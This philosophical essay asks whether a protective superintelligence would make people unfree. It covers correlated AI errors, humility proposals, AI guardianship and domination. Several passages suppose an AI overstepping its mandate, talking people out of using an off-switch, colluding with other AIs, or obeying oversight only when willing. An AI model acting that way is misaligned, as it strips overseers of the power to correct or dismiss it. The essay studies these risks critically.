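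Harm to others therefore has to be a reason to intervene that other reasons can outweigh. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) suggests that it seems wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. Luck expects a superintelligence to see the line between such cases much more clearly than we do. It might well know exactly how much harm a scolding does. But people normally settle through politics how much danger they may impose on each other, and, as Estlund argued about expertise in general, knowing the odds better doesn't give anyone the authority to settle it for them.

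Prevention also restricts people who were never dangerous. If ten million people learn some technique in biology and ten of them would misuse it, forbidding the technique stops those ten but denies it to the other 9,999,990. The AI could instead let everyone learn it and watch them all, but nearly ten million harmless people would lose their privacy. Both policies are meant to protect potential victims, so the objection to them is Mill's complaint about preventing crime, not a complaint about paternalism.

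*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways in which a superintelligence's legal authority could spread beyond a specified task, such as monitoring threats to human existence. Legislatures might see the AI do its job well and vote to give it others. In an emergency, it might act outside its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards because it worked. Its authority could also spread because problems are rarely separate from one another. An AI responsible for preventing pandemics has a reason to regulate farms, then air travel, and then what everybody eats, since people in poor health may catch and spread more infections. Every step would protect other people, but the AI would end up making even minor decisions about each person's diet.

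Rost suggests three safeguards: a constitution that is hard to amend, rules for emergencies agreed in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. These are familiar, but all three would have to hold at once against an AI that could usually show, perhaps truthfully, that extending its powers would save lives.

### One mistake for everyone

Suppose 1,000 people each have a different human carer, and each carer has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly banning them from swimming in the sea. About 50 people will be wrongly kept out of the water. The other 950 will swim, and most will come home safe and happy. A woman who has been banned can then point to the swimmers as evidence that her carer is mistaken, and so can her daughter or an inspector.

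If one AI applying a single policy replaced the 1,000 carers and had the same error rate, there would be a 95 per cent chance that it wrongly restricted nobody and a 5 per cent chance that it wrongly restricted all 1,000 people. The expected number of people wrongly restricted would still be 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, but if the AI were wrong, nobody would be left unrestricted to compare them with.

This matters because a mistake does more damage the longer it lasts. If comparison exposes the human carers' mistakes after a year, the 50 people lose 50 years of swimming in total. If the AI's mistake lasts 40 years because nothing exposes it, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 × 40 = 2,000 years. To do as little damage as the carers, the AI would need an error rate 40 times lower, or 0.125 per cent. A superintelligence could be that accurate, and the example gives no reason to think it would be worse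 than human carers overall. But being only somewhat more accurate than they are would not be enough to keep the expected loss as low as theirs.

Real carers are less independent than the ones in the example. They go on the same courses, obey the same regulations and copy each other, so a whole country can make the same mistake. Perske noticed what American services were doing wrong partly because he went to Sweden and Denmark, where some people were doing it differently. Researchers could likewise doubt that German care homes restrained people only for safety, because some homes used restraints much more than others. If a single caretaker AI had looked after people on both continents in 1970, Perske would have had no independently run services to compare with the American ones.

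An AI would probably tailor its decisions to each person instead of issuing a blanket ban. That would help if it was wrong about the local currents. But if it gave too little weight to loneliness, for example, the same error would affect every decision and be harder to notice because the decisions would all look different.

Computer scientists study a smaller version of this problem, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", where many institutions rely on the same system. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan as showing that the shared system's errors become perfectly correlated, which removes the benefit of having many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the same work to show that a shared scoring rule may look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Care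 homes could end up in this position without anyone planning it if each bought the best system on the market.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a labour market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms rank applicants independently and at random, the chance that a given applicant gets no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm instead picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but those whom the models misjudged could not rely on another firm to judge them correctly.

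### A humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests designing superintelligent systems to be humble, cautious and multilateral, which might keep them from making everybody live with their mistakes. He is mainly worried about human extinction, but the proposal applies to overprotection at least as well.

His model of humility is a professor teaching Kant. She knows far more than her students and could out-argue any of them, but she allows that a student might be right about some passage. A superintelligence could stay humble in the same way by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed with it. Caution means taking a small step, seeing what happens and how people react, and then reassessing. A multilateral AI seeks approval from people, and from other AIs with different designs or goals, instead of acting alone, and it presents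 its arguments evenhandedly without manipulating anyone.

One reason Schwitzgebel wants this is that, under many standard theories of ethics and decision-making, each agent should bring about whichever outcome it calculates to be best. In effect, each agent then decides for the whole world. If one agent judges A best and can bring it about alone, A will happen even if 99 per cent of people think B is better. When a human carer acts with such confidence, the damage is limited to the home.

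In the beach example, caution would restore most of what the scattered carers provided. The AI could try its ban on 50 of the 1,000 people for a year and let the other 950 swim. If the ban is a mistake, 50 people lose a summer of swimming, and comparing them with the other 950 would reveal the mistake. The AI would extend the ban only if the swimmers came to harm. The 50 might reasonably object to being chosen, so a cautious AI that also sought approval would look for volunteers.

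Caution, though, has the drawback of favouring whatever is already in place. Schwitzgebel cites Edmund Burke, who distrusted the French Revolution because sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. A Burkean AI would hesitate to ban anything in a world where people still take their own risks, but after two generations of protection it would also hesitate to lift the bans, because restoring freedom would by then be disruptive.

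Consulting other AIs may also help less than one would hope. If two AIs each have a 5 per cent chance of making a particular mistake, and a ban requires both to agree, they would impose it wrongly 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, provided their errors were independent. If the second made the mistake in half of the cases where the first did, the figure would be 2.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that language models do share errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When one model marked another's work, it tended to give credit for wrong answers that it would have chosen itself.

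These results come from exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about superintelligences. How much agreement to expect from independent models is also debatable, since some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the apparent excess of agreement can almost vanish depending on the baseline the analyst assumes. Still, a second AI's agreement is probably less reassuring than it seems. Humans make more mistakes than a superintelligence would, but probably different ones, so even a very confident AI has some reason to consult them.

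Schwitzgebel also draws on Daoism to imagine a superintelligence that regards humans much as a nature lover regards wild animals, letting their lives take a sometimes painful course instead of intervening for their supposed benefit. A reader, Jared Harris, replied that such an AI might still come to preserve people as natural beauty regardless of what they wanted, or to manage them invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

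### Getting rid of a guardian

Human carers are accountable to other people. Relatives can complain, inspectors can visit, and courts can remove a ward from a carer's control. In the United States, a court can appoint a guardian for an adult it finds unable to manage her own affairs. The guardian takes over most of her legal rights, usually for the rest of her life. According to Wood and Pogach's *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (2018), a court may end the guardianship on any of three grounds: she has regained the ability to make decisions, she now has enough support to make them without a guardian, or new evidence shows that she doesn't meet the legal criteria for having one.

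In one case, a woman in her mid-thirties in Washington, DC, had a medical crisis and could not consent to the care that would save her life. A relative became her guardian and consented for her. She survived and went to a nursing home, which she then wanted to leave. She seemed able to live outside it, but her guardian would not help plan the move. Pogach, then working for a disability rights organisation, represented her, and the court restored her rights.

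Such terminations are rare. A study by the American Bar Association found only 275 in four states over three years, or about 23 per state per year. The records are too poor to show what share of guardianships that is. One reason for the low number is that many wards have conditions that will not improve, such as advanced dementia, but the procedure is also hard to use. A ward has to hire a lawyer even though a court has declared her unable to make contracts, and only twelve states guarantee her one. Her guardian may oppose her, out of concern for her safety or for money. Yet some wards may never have needed a guardian, because a less restrictive arrangement would have been enough, according to Financial Advisor's *Adults Under Guardianship Should Have Chance to Regain Rights, ABA Says*.

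In practice, many people under human guardianship can't dismiss their guardians either, so the contrast with an AI is smaller than it first appears. A difference remains because all three grounds require a judge who is outside the arrangement and whom the guardian has to obey. The woman in Washington needed only one court to take her side. If all of humanity were the ward, the judge would be a ward too, and the AI would follow the judge's order only if it was willing to.

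Rules about reporting and inspection would not obviously help. Rost points out that officials who are weak on one kind of accountability can usually be strong on another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governor has to answer questions from legislators, who can eventually replace him. With a superintelligence, these checks would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can tell for themselves whether it is doing well. A formal power to override the AI is also of little use if nobody can exercise it in practice.

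### Masters who do no harm

The philosopher Philip Pettit has given the most influential modern account of what is wrong with power like this. In his view, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it doesn't control it, even if it is wise and kind. In Persuasion, Pettit describes the Romans' example of a slave who is unfree because he has a master, even though the master is gentle, lets him do more or less what he likes, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him.

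Robert Sparrow applied this to AI in 2023. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had remarked that if we're lucky the machines might keep us as pets, and Sparrow replied that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and listen to the answers. A decent government does this too, but citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would do as they liked only because it let them. Sparrow expects that they would put a good deal of effort into trying to please it.

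The climber objects that the AI locked the door of the hut, but Sparrow's objection would stand even if the AI had never locked a door. An AI that let everybody climb, drink and sail in bad weather would satisfy Perske completely and still dominate people in Pettit's sense. The domination objection is therefore to having such a carer at all, whether it protects people too much, too little or the right amount.

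Sparrow allows one exception. Human freedom would survive if a friendly AI *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and he is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would count as an agent, and so as genuinely intelligent. Luck thinks the second doubt goes too far, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

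A bigger problem with the exception is the word "interests". The AI correctly calculated that the climb would leave the woman in the hut 80 points worse off, so keeping her in served her interests, if we ignore how upset she was. An AI incapable of acting against people's interests could still have locked her in. The exception would protect her only if the AI could not act against her interests *as she judges them*, which is closer to what Pettit has in mind. But then the AI could never overrule a competent adult for her own good, and it would no longer be a caretaker in the sense used here.

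If the AI's idea of human interests could never be changed, a single mistake would again be permanent, as Sparrow recognizes. The designers might misunderstand what people care about, or people might come to care about other things, and nobody could correct the AI.

Luck adds that an AI incapable of acting against humanity's interests might not be desirable. He imagines humans who use their superintelligence to become rich and decadent, and then decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. The AI would let this happen unless it could oppose them. Luck concludes that we should want freedom, but not so much that we can't be "dominated for the right reasons". He compares this with parents, who have, and should have, power over their children that the children can't control.

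The comparison with parents is weak, as Luck partly admits, because children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Children also grow up. The alien story is a better comparison, but the humans in it are about to kill others. Like the example of the parent with the cigarette, it supports a power to protect victims, which the harm principle already allows, but not a power to stop a woman from climbing a mountain.

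### Is power that nobody uses a loss of freedom?

Many philosophers reject Pettit's starting point. They think a person is unfree to do something only if somebody prevents her from doing it, so a master who prevents nothing takes no freedom away. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) defends a version of this view in which a person can be unfree to act even if she never tries, so long as someone would stop her if she did. Kramer also applies this to combinations of actions. Suppose a master would lock up his slave for insulting him. The slave can insult his master or go to market, but he is unfree to insult his master and then go to market.

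By Kramer's standard, whether a caretaker AI makes people less free depends on what it is disposed to do. If it would stop anyone who attempted a climb with more than a 1 per cent risk of death, people are already unfree to make those climbs, even if they don't want to. If it would never stop anyone from risking her own life, it doesn't reduce climbers' freedom, however powerful it is. Most people who dislike the idea of an overprotective machine probably have something like this standard in mind.

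Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, thinks that Kramer still concedes too much to Pettit. Goldwater argues that walls and laws interfere with people the whole time they are in place. A prisoner who sits quietly in his cell is unfree even if he never touches the bars, and a law against white houses restricts homeowners even before anyone enforces it. On this view, there can't be a slave whose master doesn't interfere with him, just as there can't be a prisoner whose cell doesn't. The argument fits an AI that has announced rules better than one that has no rules about people's private risks but could make some later.

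An AI carer that cannot be dismissed tests Pettit's view that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. His critics object that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then everyone always has been, because any woman's neighbours could band together and lock her in her house. A defender of Pettit can answer that the neighbours would first have to agree among themselves, and that she could call the police. The AI would not need anyone's agreement, and she would have nobody to call for help. The AI's power differs from the neighbours' only in degree, but Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees.

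Luck also tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. If we should not want anything that could interfere with us in ways we can't control, we should hope that God does not exist, since nobody can overthrow God either. Some people do hope that, but those who don't must reject part of Sparrow's argument or find a relevant difference between God and the AI. One possible difference is that the God Luck describes is good by definition, whereas the AI could have a design fault because people would have built it, or built whatever built it.

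Somebody who isn't persuaded by Pettit can still accept this last point. A carer that can't be dismissed is acceptable only as long as it stays good and right. The example of the beach suggests that people might not notice if it went wrong, and even if they did, they would have no way to act on it. On this reasoning, power that does no harm takes nothing from people today, but it removes the remedy they would want later.

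### Could the AI tie its own hands?

A benevolent AI might agree with all this and offer to limit itself, most simply by promising never to stop a competent adult from risking her own life. It might keep that promise for a thousand years. For Kramer, a reliable promise of this sort would be enough, because the AI would not be disposed to interfere. For Pettit, it would change very little, because a master who promises to leave his slave alone is still a master if he can break the promise with impunity.

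To meet Pettit's complaint, the AI would have to give up its power, for example by building people a switch that it could not disable. Rost explains why this is difficult. A superintelligence that accepts correction might do so because it values being correctable, because its construction makes resistance impossible, or because it isn't clever enough to resist. The first requires its designers to have given it the right values, nobody has demonstrated the second at this level of ability, and the third contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the AI might reason its way to accepting human control because its work depends on people's trust. That would be welcome, but people would again be relying on the AI's opinion. And if an AI that out-argued champion debaters could always talk people out of using the switch, it might never need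 to disable it.

Rost thinks that having several superintelligences watch each other might reduce both the danger of a single failure and the problem of domination. People would then have some leverage, as small countries sometimes do between large ones. But they would also depend on the AIs not making a deal with each other or making the same mistake.

A more modest offer is a fixed term. Rost's hypothetical AI has to seek reauthorisation periodically, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve it. But people can only really dismiss the AI if they can manage without it. If nobody can drive, diagnose an illness or choose a pension without its help, people will renew its term every time, much as a woman who hasn't cooked for thirty years might keep a guardian she dislikes. An AI that wanted people to be able to dismiss it would therefore have to let some of them go on driving, practising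 medicine and running their own towns, and accept the accidents that followed.
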